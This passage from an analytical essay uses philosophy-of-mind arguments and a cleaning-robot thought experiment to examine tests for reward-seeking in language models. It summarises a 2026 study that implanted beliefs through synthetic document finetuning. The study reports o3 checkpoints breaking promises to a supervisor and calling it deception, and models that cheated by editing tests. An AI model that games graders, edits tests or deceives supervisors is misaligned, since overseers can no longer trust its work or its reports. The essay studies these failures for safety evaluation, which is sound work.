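- **Other people's approval.** Batson and his colleagues created a situation in which nobody could think badly of a participant for refusing. People who reported more empathy still offered more help. In a second study that varied both empathy and the chance of disapproval, empathy increased helping whether that chance was low or high.
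- **A better mood.** Robert Cialdini and his colleagues (1987) proposed that empathy makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. When participants believed that a drug had temporarily fixed their mood, so that helping could not improve it, empathy no longer led to much more helping. Batson's group replied with experiments in which participants expected their mood to improve soon anyway. Empathic participants helped about as much as before.

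Cialdini and his colleagues raised a different kind of objection in 1997. They found that empathy no longer predicted willingness to help once they accounted for how far people felt at one with the person in need. If the helper sees part of herself in the victim, it is unclear whether she wants the victim's relief for another person or for herself. Making it easier to leave can't settle this, because it lets the helper get relief without helping the victim but doesn't show whether she counts the victim's relief as partly her own. Batson's group disputed the finding, and researchers still disagree about whether empathy produces altruism.

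The experiments have been more successful against particular self-interested explanations than against self-interest in general. Each experiment rules out a proposed reward or makes it less likely, but critics can always propose another or suggest that several operate together. An observer of the robot has the same problem if their list of possible rewards is incomplete.

### Rules for an artificial agent

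Suppose an engineer edits the robot's program to remove its interest in clean floors, and the robot stops polishing even though polishing still raises the score. Condition 2 predicts this for a robot that wanted the score only for the sake of clean floors, but an imprecise edit could also stop a robot that wants the score for its own sake from polishing. The engineer therefore has to check what else the edit changed.

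| What the edit may have damaged | Why the result would mislead | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A robot that can't tell dull floors from shiny ones may not notice a chance to polish | Ask it to sort photographs of floors |
| Knowledge of the link | It may still want the score but no longer know that polishing raises it | Ask it to predict the score after each chore |
| General competence or drive | It may have given up on every chore that takes effort | Give it an unrelated chore at the same cost, such as watering plants |
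| Nothing in particular, but any edit disrupts it | It may stop because of the disturbance | Make an edit of the same size to something irrelevant in an identical robot |

The third control serves the same purpose as the rats' second lever, and the fourth serves the same purpose as the group with separate pellets and injections. Before relying on any of them, the engineer should confirm that the robot has lost its interest in clean floors. As in the eating test, the engineer can turn off the scoring program and offer the robot a clean floor if it gives up something small. A robot that has lost interest will refuse. This check breaks the link between floor and score, so even an observer who changes dispositions needs at least one trial that breaks the link.

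The edit can also go too far. Lithium chloride makes a rat dislike pellets, rather than just making it indifferent to them. The robot with weights (0.5, 0.5) keeps polishing when *a* is 0, because it has a separate interest in the score. But if the edit makes the robot dislike clean floors, so that *a* is −0.5, polishing is worth only 0.5 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.05, which is below the 0.2 needed to make it worthwhile, and the robot stops. An observer would wrongly conclude that it had cared about the score only for the sake of the floor. To detect this, the engineer can check whether the robot will make an effort to avoid a clean floor, perhaps by tipping out its own dustbin.

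If the engineer cannot completely remove the robot's interest in steps, she may only need to weaken it and measure the highest cost at which the robot will still polish. In the model, that cost is *b* + *ap*. The table shows how it changes for two of the robots as the engineer reduces *a*, with *p* fixed at 0.9.

| Interest in clean floors | Robot that started at (1, 0) | Robot that started at (0.5, 0.5) |
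|---|---|---|
| Full strength | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Half strength | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Quarter strength | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| None (extrapolated) | 0 | 0.50 |

At the usual cost of 0.2, both robots still polish at quarter strength, so an observer who watched only whether they polished would see no difference. But their limits differ and head towards different values. This method needs a separate measure of how much interest in clean floors remains, and real desires may not add up as neatly as the weights do.

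The engineer should then take an unedited copy of the robot and remove its interest in the score instead. If the robot stops pursuing the score in the first experiment and keeps pursuing clean floors in the second, it meets both conditions. The first experiment alone can't rule out that each pursuit depends on the other. In both experiments, the engineer should include an unfamiliar chore among those offered, to avoid mistaking a habit for a goal.

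### The separate-machinery objection

In *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* (2006), the philosopher Mark Greenberg raises an objection to Fodor that bears on any attempt to remove one connection and watch another. He argues that the mechanism behind the connection that is supposed to fix a symbol's meaning generally includes a part that the symbol's other connections don't share. If something destroyed only that part, the supposedly basic connection would disappear and the supposedly dependent ones would survive, so they don't depend on it in the way Fodor requires.

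For example, cows cause a person's symbol for cows through her eyes, ears and nose, and the thought that platypuses aren't mammals causes it through memory and inference. If she lost all her senses, no cow could make her think of cows, but the thought about platypuses still could. Her symbol would then not mean "cow" under Fodor's second condition.

Fodor might answer that his conditions are only sufficient, so he can limit himself to the cases in which they hold. Greenberg addresses this answer in his first argument, maintaining that we have to ask whether the laws that govern actual symbols depend on one another as the theory requires. If they generally don't, the theory doesn't explain what those symbols mean. Adams and Aizawa raise a related objection, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a hallucinogen or a well-placed microelectrode could trigger nearly any symbol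 in the brain, whether or not dogs or cows could.

The objection can be applied to goals by imagining a robot that wants only a clean floor. It has its own camera for finding dirt, and it can also read the score that the ceiling camera produces. When its own camera breaks, it can no longer see the floor and relies entirely on the score. If the score is low, the robot brushes its way around the room until the score rises. An observer who thinks the broken camera has ended the robot's pursuit of clean floors will see that it still pursues the score. Condition 2 then seems to fail, and the robot seems to have an interest in scores for their own sake.

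But the robot is still interested in floors and has only lost a way of finding out about them. The observer can check this by convincing the robot, as before, that every photograph now gets full marks. A robot that wants a clean floor will stop consulting the score. Rather than stay on its charger, it may brush the whole room every morning to be safe, or ask its owner to look for crumbs.

The objection is therefore more serious for Fodor than for the test. His laws connect cows in the world to a symbol in the head, so eyes and ears are part of how those laws work. A disposition to choose what one expects to produce a clean floor doesn't include a camera. When the robot pursues the score for the sake of the floor, it does so because it wants a clean floor and believes the score will help it get one. If it stopped wanting a clean floor, it would stop pursuing both the floor and the score.

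The objection could return in a different form if the robot's desires worked independently. Suppose the robot first valued a high score as a sign of a clean floor, but now wants the score directly, through a separate part of its program. Removing its interest in clean floors would then leave its pursuit of the score intact. A result like this refutes Fodor's theory, because everybody already agrees what the symbol means and the theory gives the wrong answer. In the test, the same result shows that the robot now has two goals, even though one grew out of the other.

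Greenberg (2010), in *Thoughts Without Masters*, proposes replacing dispositions with responsibility. On his view, a belief involves a concept if the thinker is subject to a standard associated with it, even if she can't meet that standard. A designer who calls it a malfunction when the robot tapes a picture over the lens similarly holds the robot to the standard of a clean floor. That may be a reasonable way to judge the robot's work, but we can't use it to predict what the robot will do when it can get the score but not a clean floor.

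In practice, a trained program's ability to recognize clean floors may not be separate from its desire for them, so an edit aimed at the desire could remove both. The photograph-sorting control would reveal the damage, but to run the test, the engineer would still need a way to remove only the desire.

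## Running the test on language models

A language model's reward comes from a grader, which may be a person, a set of automatic checks or another model. The equivalent of the clean floor is whatever its users or developers want from it. There is no camera to cover, so to separate the two, an observer has to convince the model that the grader rewards one thing and the users want another, and then set a task on which it can't satisfy both.

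In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research published an experiment of this kind. They mainly studied OpenAI's reasoning model o3, at several points in a long run of reinforcement learning that improved its capabilities and included no safety training. They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is close to the cleaning robot's reward-directed disposition, and they measure it by breaking the link in the model's beliefs.

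### Why telling the model is unreliable

The easiest way to change those beliefs is to write them in the prompt, which sometimes works. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a late o3 checkpoint (a copy of the model saved late in training) that was told to give a random odd number. A stray block of text beside the request mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

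A capable model may not believe what it reads in a prompt, or may think the conflict it describes is a test. In one transcript, a model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. It then behaved just as a model that cares about users would, although it was acting for reward.

Højmark and colleagues gave models short Python problems with a note saying, for example, that the grader preferred single quotes and users preferred double quotes. They then swapped the preferences and compared the answers. When they also told a model to please one party above all others, the comparison correctly identified that party. Without that instruction, both an early and a late o3 checkpoint leaned towards the grader, regardless of where the note appeared in the prompt.

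The method can detect an interest in reward, but it could not establish whether that interest had grown between the two checkpoints. When the note was in the system's or developer's instructions, the early checkpoint leaned further towards the grader than the late one did. When the note was in the user's message, the lean towards the grader over users grew from 56 to 69 percentage points, while the lean towards the grader over OpenAI's leadership hardly changed (50 and 48). The late checkpoint also followed ordinary instructions less reliably, which would weaken its response to any note.

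GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, leaned towards the grader by 19 and 40 points in two such comparisons. When the researchers added one line naming the task "subtle_bug", which encourages models to think about what a task is really testing, the figures became −9 and −5. One irrelevant line would therefore change whether the test classified the model as a reward-seeker.

### Teaching a belief with invented documents

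*Synthetic document finetuning* changes what a model believes before it sees the task. Finetuning means training an existing model further on a smaller body of text, and here the text is fictional:

1. Researchers describe a world in which the belief is true. In one such world, OpenAI's grader gives higher marks to code with list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python, than to code with explicit loops.
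2. A language model breaks the description into separate facts.
3. It then writes thousands of documents around those facts, including news articles, academic papers and internal memos. Højmark and colleagues used about 4,600 documents per belief, or 10 million tokens (words and pieces of words).
4. The researchers train the model under study to predict the text of these documents, as it once learned from ordinary text.

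The prompt for the later task then contains nothing about what the grader prefers, so nothing in it looks like a trap. Højmark and colleagues adapted the method from Stewart Slocum and colleagues, who had found that models apply beliefs taught this way to related tasks and keep them under hostile questioning.

The documents describe what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond to it. Otherwise the model might copy the models in the documents, and its behaviour would not be evidence about its goals. For the same reason, most of the beliefs concern style choices that don't affect code quality: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotes, and whether a program should handle errors or stop at them. If a model changes its style on these points, it is probably trying to please someone.

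### Setting the grader against somebody else

In a preliminary version, each copy of a model learned only one party's preference. This failed because a model could infer one party's preference from another's. The researchers trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that a fictional EU regulation required comprehensions. The model switched to comprehensions, reasoning that the leadership would want to comply with EU law. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. It could also make the assistant mentioned earlier, which thinks that users want whatever gets rewarded, look like a reward-seeker.

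The researchers therefore taught each copy two opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops, and the other copy learned the reverse. If *R* is the share of answers that contain comprehensions, the measure is

*R*(grader prefers comprehensions, users prefer loops) − *R*(grader prefers loops, users prefer comprehensions).

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues convert each share to log-odds, ln(*R* / (1 − *R*)), when they average over many tasks, because a share near 0 or 1 can move only slightly further in that direction. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% and a rise from 90% to 96% are both increases of about one unit.

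The researchers compared the grader with three other parties: users, OpenAI's leadership and the EU regulation, which they included as a party that a programming assistant should care little about. They also compared these three with one another. They matched the amount of training text about each party to within about 500 tokens, so that no party could win a comparison just because more of the text was about it.

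### Checking the method on models with known goals

To test whether the measure identifies a goal that a model actually has, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. One learned to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. On short Python problems, the measure identified the right party for all three. The version that pleased the grader, for instance, favoured the grader over users by 81 percentage points when choosing between comprehensions and loops.

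On the three other sets of tasks, however, the version that had learned to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to the training rather than the measure, because the original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader and this version had learned its new goal least well. That is plausible, since the training did move the model towards users. But the answer would be uncertain for a model whose training nobody knew.

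Redwood Research provided two models for an independent check. It had trained both on programming problems, rewarding any solution that passed the tests, and both had learned to cheat by editing the tests. In the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, the mean shift towards the grader on comprehensions was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original. In Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood Research already had the impression that gpt-oss-120b had become more reward-seeking than Kimi K2.5.

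The documents never mentioned editing tests. If the models had learned only to edit tests, a grader's liking for comprehensions should not have affected their behavior, so their response suggests that they aim more generally for what graders reward.

### What changed as o3 trained

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four o3 checkpoints. They finetuned 36 separate copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three matters of style, six pairs of parties and two directions. The copies did 14 sets of programming tasks. Ten of these sets involved an ethical conflict, such as whether to falsify a compliance report, but the researchers scored only the style of the code.

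Averaged over all 14, o3's lean towards the grader grew against every opponent between the earliest and latest checkpoints (the estimated probability of growth rounds to 1.000 for each). Comparisons that left out the grader changed much less, which is evidence that o3 had not simply become more responsive to whatever it read during finetuning. However, o3 probably did come to favour users more strongly over the EU regulation (estimated probability 0.98), so training may also have had a small general effect.

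The trend varied across tasks. In a set of ethical dilemmas, the probability that o3's tendency to favour the grader over users had grown was only 0.17. Højmark and colleagues do not know why, but they suspect that o3 recalls the implanted beliefs less often in some tasks. If so, a flat result could mean either that the tendency had not grown or that o3 had not recalled the implanted beliefs about the grader.

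Style is harmless, so the researchers also taught o3 beliefs about honesty. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and taught the other copy the reverse. Both copies then got a programming task that required a particular file-editing tool, but to get the necessary permission, they had to promise a supervisor never to use that tool. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which o3 made the promise and broke it.

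| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time before it saw the documents. Documents describing a grader that rewards finishing therefore made no difference, but documents describing a grader that rewards honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. The simplest explanation is that o3 already expected reward for finishing. Someone who tested only the copy that broke 9% of its promises would have thought it fairly honest.

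The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after either set of documents than before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that so much text about honesty made honesty more salient, regardless of who was said to want it. This is a reason to compare the two copies with each other rather than with the original model. In a second task, where o3 could avoid serious consequences by falsifying regulatory reports, the difference between the two beliefs again had a small effect on the early checkpoint and a large effect on the late one.

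### The two missing cells

To learn which pursuit depends on the other, an observer should change what the grader rewards without changing what users want, and separately change what users want without changing what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues do neither in their main experiments, where they reverse the other party's preference whenever they reverse the grader's.

Covering every combination takes four copies of the model. This table gives invented percentages for how often five imaginary models would use comprehensions.

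| Imaginary model | Both prefer comprehensions | Only the grader does | Only users do | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows users | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Follows the grader | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Responds equally to both | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Ignores both | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Uses loops unless both object | 90% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The model that follows users keeps doing so when the grader's preference conflicts with theirs, and drops the grader's preference when users no longer share it. Its goal concerns the outcome, if the outcome is what users want. The model that follows the grader does the opposite and is a reward-seeker. The model that responds equally to both pursues each one's preference independently of the other's.

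The published method uses only the two middle columns of percentages. It correctly separates the first two models, with results of −80 and +80, but gives 0 for the other three. The outer columns are needed to distinguish a model with two goals from one with no interest in either party.

The missing cells also have a simple mathematical role. Let *G* be the grader's influence, meaning the average change in the use of comprehensions when only the grader's preference changes, and let *U* be the users' influence, defined in the same way. Then

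*G* − *U* = *R*(only the grader) − *R*(only users)

*G* + *U* = *R*(both) − *R*(neither).

The published experiments therefore measure the difference between the two influences, and the missing cells would measure their sum. That sum cannot exceed 100 percentage points, so the difference alone limits how large each influence can be. For the cheating gpt-oss-120b, the difference was 86 points, so the other parties' average influence can be at most (100 − 86) / 2 = 7 points.

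In the promise experiment, the leadership takes the place of users. The gap at the early checkpoint is 16 points, so the grader's influence there is at most (100 + 16) / 2 = 58 points. At the late checkpoint it is at least 78, assuming that o3 is not less likely to do something because the leadership wants it. So, apart from sampling error, the grader's influence on this task must have grown, whatever the missing cells contain. The leadership's influence is much less certain. It was at most 42 points at the early checkpoint and at most 11 at the late one, but it may have been close to zero throughout.

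Like the robot's direct choice, the four cells can miss a weak interest in reward, because users have a preference in all of them. The observer should add a copy of the model that believes users don't mind which style it uses, but that the grader rewards the one that takes more work.

The four cells also do not show whether a copy that sides with the leadership on honesty wants to be honest or only wants approval, like a robot that cleans to please its owner. The observer could test this with a task on which the leadership would mistakenly approve of a dishonest answer.

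Apollo Research has released its synthetic documents, and anyone can download gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, so other groups could run the missing cells on those models. Repeating the o3 results would require OpenAI's internal checkpoints.

### Is the model treating the grader as a guide?

The contrastive design prevents belief transfer only if the model keeps both preferences in mind as it works. When researchers asked directly, every o3 checkpoint could usually say what each party preferred. But during the tasks, o3's written reasoning almost never mentioned any party except the grader. In one published transcript, o3 recalls that the grader rewards single quotes but doesn't mention that the leadership wants double quotes. If o3 had forgotten the leadership's preference at that moment, it may have thought single quotes would please everybody.

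Højmark and colleagues repeated their analysis using only answers in which o3 correctly recalled at least one party's preference and confused none. The lean towards the grader still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 against each opponent. However, an answer in which o3 recalls only the grader's preference passes this filter. A better filter would require o3 to recall both preferences correctly, but it might leave too few answers to analyse. The existing filter already removes about 99% of the early checkpoint's answers on each of the ten added sets of tasks.

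A transcript from the promise experiment is stronger evidence, because o3 recalls that the leadership treats every broken commitment as a failure, yet still breaks its promise and calls this "explicit deception". However, it treats the leadership's wishes as a competing grading standard, arguing that the leadership's rule can't apply to this task because the grader will run tests on the code. The researchers chose the transcript by hand, so we can't use it to estimate how often o3 reasons this way.

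A model might also think that a company's graders are better evidence of what the company wants than its leaders' announcements. To test this, an observer could add documents in which the developers discover that their grader rewards the wrong thing, regret it, and cannot fix it until the following month. A model that follows the grader only as evidence of what the company wants should then stop following it, while a reward-seeker should keep following it.

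### Does it want approval for something else?

Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as protection from modification. Their results therefore do not distinguish between the fitness-seekers on Redwood Research's list.

An observer could separate some of these possibilities by teaching the model another belief about what approval leads to. Suppose one copy learns that developers use the grader's marks to change the model, and another learns that nobody looks at the marks. If only the first copy follows the grader, approval was a means to another goal. If both do, approval itself is a better candidate for the goal.

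### Did the finetuning change more than beliefs?

There is direct evidence that the documents weakened goals as well as changing beliefs. The three versions of gpt-oss-120b with known goals chose their own party's option in 67% to 72% of a separate set of conflicts before reading the documents, and in 37% to 46% afterwards. Their own party still won about three times as often as either of the others, so the measure could identify it, but an ideal test would not weaken the goal.

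Using two mirror-image copies helps because both are finetuned on nearly the same kind of text, and a side effect common to both cancels out. Repeated finetuning also gave stable results. Five runs of one setting, using a smaller model and an earlier recipe, ended between 82% and 86%, though any two runs shared more than four fifths of their documents.

Neither precaution rules out a side effect that differs between checkpoints. If the documents weakened o3's concern for users more at the late checkpoint than at the early one, the lean towards the grader would seem to grow even if o3's original goals had not changed. Comparing the original and finetuned models on a broad range of unrelated prompts would help to detect this, but Højmark and colleagues did not do so.

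The researchers checked several other ways training might have produced the trend. Later checkpoints produce longer reasoning and mention the documents more often, but the lean towards the grader was still larger at the late checkpoint among answers with reasoning of similar length. The lean also grew over training when measured in percentages instead of log-odds.

Another possibility is that o3 became a better programmer, and that programming is more closely associated with graders than with users or company leaders. The researchers propose replacing the other party with Python's official style guide, which is at least as closely associated with programming as graders are, but they had not yet run that comparison.

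### Does the model believe the documents?

Højmark and colleagues used other models to search about 80,000 transcripts for signs that a model suspected somebody had planted its beliefs, and they read the most suspicious transcripts themselves. They found one case, in which a cheating model wondered whether what it knew about grading might be "a red herring". When they asked o3 to rate how realistic some of the documents were, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower ratings than the early one, but it did so for every party, not just the grader's opponents. These results are reassuring about the doubts that models state, though a model could still have doubts that it doesn't write down.

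A model's goals can also affect its answer when it is asked what it believes. After learning both preferences, the version of gpt-oss-120b that pleased the leadership correctly reported the EU regulation's preference only 27% of the time. In some of its wrong answers, it recalled both preferences and then gave the one it thought the leadership would want to hear. Another copy of the same model, which learned only about the regulation, reported the preference correctly every time. The documents could therefore teach the belief, so the low accuracy reflects the model's goal more than a failure to learn.

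*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) uses a wider range of checks, including multiple-choice and open questions, practical tasks, questions about what would follow if the belief were true, and attempts to undermine the belief through debate or self-criticism. Its main finding is that synthetic document finetuning does not protect models from *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that learns to cheat on narrow tasks starts to misbehave more widely. Although the paper uses the technique for a different purpose, this finding is a reason not to assume that a model which can state an implanted belief will act on it everywhere. If a model does not respond to the grader's preferences, an observer should confirm that the belief affects some other decision before drawing a conclusion about the model's goal.

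### Reasoning about reward during training

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a simple environment that contains both hints about reward and a direct instruction. The model gave more weight to the hints as capability training went on. This fits the trend that Højmark and colleagues found with documents, but their own prompt-based tests are a reason not to rely on one such environment. Across five environments, the early checkpoint sought reward more in two, the late checkpoint did so in two, and the fifth showed no clear difference.

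In the same line of work, researchers gave safety-trained models more capability training, and the models' reasoning about reward increased again. According to *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, nobody had yet investigated this in depth. A reader suggests in a comment there that safety training may either undo a drive towards reward or only mask it.

In the two-weight model, safety training could undo the drive by lowering *b*, the weight on reward, or mask it by leaving *b* unchanged and teaching the language model to expect a penalty for openly choosing reward. To tell which happened, an observer could teach a safety-trained copy that no such penalty exists. If the drive was only masked, the copy should start to follow the grader again. The o3 results can't show whether safety training undoes or masks the drive, because they come from a run without it.

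The formula behind the mathematical toy model described earlier helps to explain why varied training could make reasoning about reward common. In each environment, a model's average reward is

*ps* + (1 − *p*)*l*,

where *p* is the probability that it reasons about reward on a given attempt, *s* is its average reward when it does, and *l* is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. Training raises *p* as long as *s* is greater than *l*. In a single environment, the specific skills may catch up before *p* has risen far. Variety gives *s* an advantage, because practice at reasoning about reward can help in every environment, while each specific skill helps in only one. The rarer such reasoning is at the start, the more environments it takes.

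This describes how often a model thinks about its grader, which doesn't establish what the model wants. A model might study the grader because it wants reward, or because it expects to learn what the user needs from the grader's criteria. Either motive would raise *p* in the same way. To find out which was becoming more common, researchers could run all four cells at intervals during training and see whether the grader's influence rises while users' influence falls.

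## When the test gives no verdict or a wrong one

Most of the mistakes described so far can be fixed in practice, for example by telling the robot about the photograph or adding a control. But Fodor's critics also found cases where his conditions give no verdict, or a wrong one, even when applied carefully. Several of these cases have counterparts for goals, and some are much more serious problems for the test than others.

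### Indistinguishable candidates

The word "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that people once couldn't tell apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a symbol "X" that the sight of either mineral triggered in someone at that time. If either mineral stopped triggering "X", the other would too, because nothing in that person responds to only one of them. The dependence runs both ways, so "X" meets Fodor's conditions for neither mineral. Although the person was surely thinking about something, "X" doesn't meet the conditions for jade in general either, because the law that jade triggers "X" would break if the law for either mineral did.

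One could answer that "X" meant both minerals, which is how Boghossian understands the word "jade". He argues that the same answer fails for "water". He imagines a substance, ABC, that behaves exactly like water everywhere humans could survive and differs from it only in gravity as strong as that inside a black hole. Nobody could tell the two apart, but "water" still doesn't apply to ABC. Fodor requires that Xs have actually caused some "X"s, which excludes ABC if it exists only on Pluto, so Boghossian puts traces of it in our lakes and rivers. ABC has then caused some uses of "water", but it remains an impurity, like iron pyrites in samples of gold.

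A cleaning robot whose camera has never failed is in a similar position. What follows depends on what the robot can think about.

A robot might understand floors and scores as separate things but never have known one without the other. In the two-weight model, its credences *p* and *q* are so close to 1 that we can treat them as 1, which makes polishing and scrubbing each worth *a* + *b*. Robots with weights (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) then all value each chore at 1. Their goals are untested but still determinate, because their weights differ and their valuations would diverge as soon as somebody convinced them that the camera was broken.

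Such a robot doesn't even need to be able to detect the difference. A buyer may insist on a real diamond although she couldn't tell it from a perfect imitation, and she will pay more to a jeweller she trusts. Similarly, the observer can offer the robot a choice between a clean floor and a faked photograph that it will never discover is fake. The test has an advantage here over Fodor's theory. His laws concern what triggers a symbol, so a difference that nobody can detect has no effect on them, but an agent's choice can depend on any difference it understands.

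A simpler robot might have a single internal quantity that rises when the camera's picture looks clean, and nothing that represents the floor separately from the picture or the score. It puts a weight of 1 on that quantity, and nothing inside it determines how much of that weight belongs to the floor and how much to the score. This robot's goal does seem indeterminate. Secretly wanting a clean floor would make no difference to anything the robot could do.

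The observer might try to get a verdict by teaching this robot the difference, for example by giving it a brush that feels grit and letting it discover grit on floors that look spotless. The robot could then represent the state of the floor separately from how the floor looks, and make an informed choice between them. But that choice may reveal a goal that the lesson itself created.

To find out whether the robot's goal came from its lessons, the observer can teach several copies of the robot in different ways. One copy learns about grit before scores, another learns about scores first, and a third sees many more broken cameras than dirty floors. If every copy ends up sweeping even when its camera is covered, the original robot was probably already disposed to care about the floor. If the copies end up with different goals, those goals came from the lessons, and the observer has learned only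 that the original could have acquired either goal.

Boghossian excludes ABC as an impurity because most of the local samples were water. The same reasoning can't settle whether the robot's goal is clean floors or high scores. Every clean floor in its training came with a high score, so counting examples favors neither.

The objection therefore carries over only to agents that cannot represent the difference between outcome and reward, and for them no verdict is the correct result.

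### Causes that bypass the mind

An electrode that can trigger a symbol when no dog or cow is involved poses a different kind of problem. Uslu's *Fodor's Asymmetric Dependency Theory* (2024) quotes a passage in which Adams and Aizawa imagine microelectrodes firing in just the right sequence to start the brain activity that constitutes someone's symbol for cows. They suggest that a blow to the head, a drug, a tumour or a chemical imbalance might do the same. None of these causes depends on cows triggering the symbol. Fodor's second condition requires that dependence of everything else that actually triggers the symbol, so a single independent cause violates it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that if nearly every symbol has such a cause, the condition will rarely or never hold.

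Uslu replies that a drug is only a secondary cause, because nobody could hallucinate a cow without knowing what cows look like, so the drug's power to trigger the symbol depends on cows. That may be true of how the symbol arose. But Fodor needs a dependence that holds at a given moment, and if cows suddenly lost their power to trigger the symbol, the drug could still trigger it.

The philosopher Robert Rupert avoids the problem by counting only a person's actual encounters. On his best test theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, a symbol for a natural kind means whichever kind triggers it most reliably. An electrode that nobody has implanted therefore doesn't affect what the symbol means. LSD may have triggered the symbol once or twice, but it triggers so many different symbols that it isn't especially reliable at triggering this one. Rupert's theory doesn't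 require Fodor's questions about what would happen if a connection broke, but an observer of the robot still has to ask them because the floor and the score come together on ordinary days.

For the goal version, suppose a technician accidentally adds a line to the robot's program that makes it tape a picture over the lens every day at noon. The robot wants only a clean floor, but a score-seeking robot would do the same thing. If an engineer removes its interest in clean floors, it still covers the lens at noon. Condition 2 therefore seems to fail, as it would if the robot had a separate interest in scores.

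The observer compares only two candidate goals, so she can ignore most malfunctions. For example, a short circuit that makes the robot water the plants at midnight has nothing to do with the floor or the score. The taping is harder to ignore because it looks exactly like the pursuit of one of the two goals.

The definition of a reward-directed disposition helps more, because it refers to what the agent *expects*, and the added line runs whatever the robot expects. If the observer switches off the scoring program and tells the robot, the robot will still tape up the picture at noon, although no score can result. It will also ignore any easier way to get a score. A cause that bypasses the robot's mind also bypasses its expectations, so it can't give the robot a reward-directed disposition unless it changes what the robot wants.

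Some edits do change what the robot wants. Suppose the technician's slip raises *b*, the robot's weight on a high score, from 0 to 0.5. The robot will now use the picture, or any other way it learns of, to raise the score. The observer will conclude that it has an independent interest in scores, and she will be right, because condition 4 makes the origin of a disposition irrelevant. Training also works by changing the program, so if a desire produced by a typing error weren't really the robot's own, none of its goals would be.

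An intermittent fault limits how far one verdict extends, although the electrode objection itself doesn't apply here. Suppose a loose connection raises *b* to 0.5 whenever the motor overheats. An observer who tests the robot in a cool room will find that it cares only about the floor. That is true of the robot in a cool room, but an owner who wants to know how it will behave in hot weather has to test it in the heat too.

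### When the dependence is missing but the content seems clear

Fodor used asymmetric dependence to explain both how a fox can trigger the dog symbol falsely and how a thought about platypuses can trigger the cow symbol without any mistake. Manfredi and Summerfield (1992), in *Robustness without asymmetry*, object that the disjunction problem is a cluster of related problems, which should not be assumed without argument to have the same solution. For instance, a theory that set aside every source of error would still leave unexplained why the thought prompted by platypuses is about cows. They argue that Fodor fails to give conditions that are both sufficient for meaning and free of terms that presuppose it. As their title indicates, they think a symbol can keep its meaning across many causes without the asymmetry.

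Cummins describes a symbol whose meaning seems clear although its causal connections lack the asymmetric dependence that Fodor's theory requires. In *Covariance II*, a girl called Broomhilda belongs to a tribe that needs a mouse for a potion. Mice are so rare that perhaps nobody has seen one for generations, so the children practise catching shrews instead. Broomhilda wouldn't recognise a mouse if she saw one, but she knows that mice work in the potion and shrews don't. Shrews trigger her symbol only because the training is meant for catching mice, and mice are connected with it only because she trained on shrews. Neither connection is more basic, so Fodor's theory implies that her symbol means "shrew or mouse", when it plainly means "mouse". Cummins concludes that Fodor has the explanation backwards. A shrew triggers the symbol falsely because the symbol means "mouse", regardless of which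 connection depends on the other.

Fodor replies that only Broomhilda's present dispositions count, however she was taught. Cummins finds this ad hoc. It also doesn't obviously help, because her present dispositions favour shrews, if anything.

A goal can likewise be clear when the dependence runs both ways. Suppose a robot wants a clean floor together with a high score confirming it, and doesn't care about either one alone. If it lost interest in either part, it would give up the other, so it fails both sets of conditions. This happens because the list of candidate goals omits the combination, which the observer can add. The robot will work whenever it can get both and never when it can get only one, however little effort a chore takes. That distinguishes it from the robot with weights (0.5, 0.5), which will work for either one alone when the effort counts for less than 0.5.

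A miser seems to present the opposite difficulty, since his pursuit of money once depended on wanting the things it buys and no longer does. Let those things be the outcome and the money be the reward. As a young man he wanted money for a house, good dinners and holidays, and he would have stopped working overtime if he had lost interest in them. At seventy he no longer wants any of them, but he still saves and counts his money every night.

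The test is meant to identify what the miser wants money for, and that has changed. When he was twenty he wanted the things he could buy, but by seventy he wants the money itself. An observer who relied on the history of his desire would wrongly conclude that he still wanted money for what it could buy. If this were a case about meaning, it would count against Fodor. The miser's word "money" means the same thing at seventy as it did at twenty, so the dependence he has lost can't be what gave the word its meaning.

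A badly chosen offer can give the wrong verdict on the old miser. If somebody offers him banknotes that will be worthless tomorrow, he may turn them down because worthless notes are no longer money to him. The observer may then wrongly conclude that he wants only what money buys. A better offer is gold that he can visit in a vault with his name on the door but can never spend. This should delight the miser, but the young man would have no use for it. The robot's observer can make the same mistake, because a robot that wants high scores may not regard a number from a disconnected scoring program as a score.

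The miser is therefore not a counterexample to the test. The robot that wants a confirmed clean floor is a problem only for an observer who has not included that goal among the candidates.

### Two ways to remove the same disposition

The conditions refer to what an agent would do if it stopped pursuing something, but an agent can stop for more than one reason. Cummins raises this difficulty for Fodor with mice and shrews, which both trigger a person's mouse symbol by looking mousy. The table shows three ways of breaking these connections.

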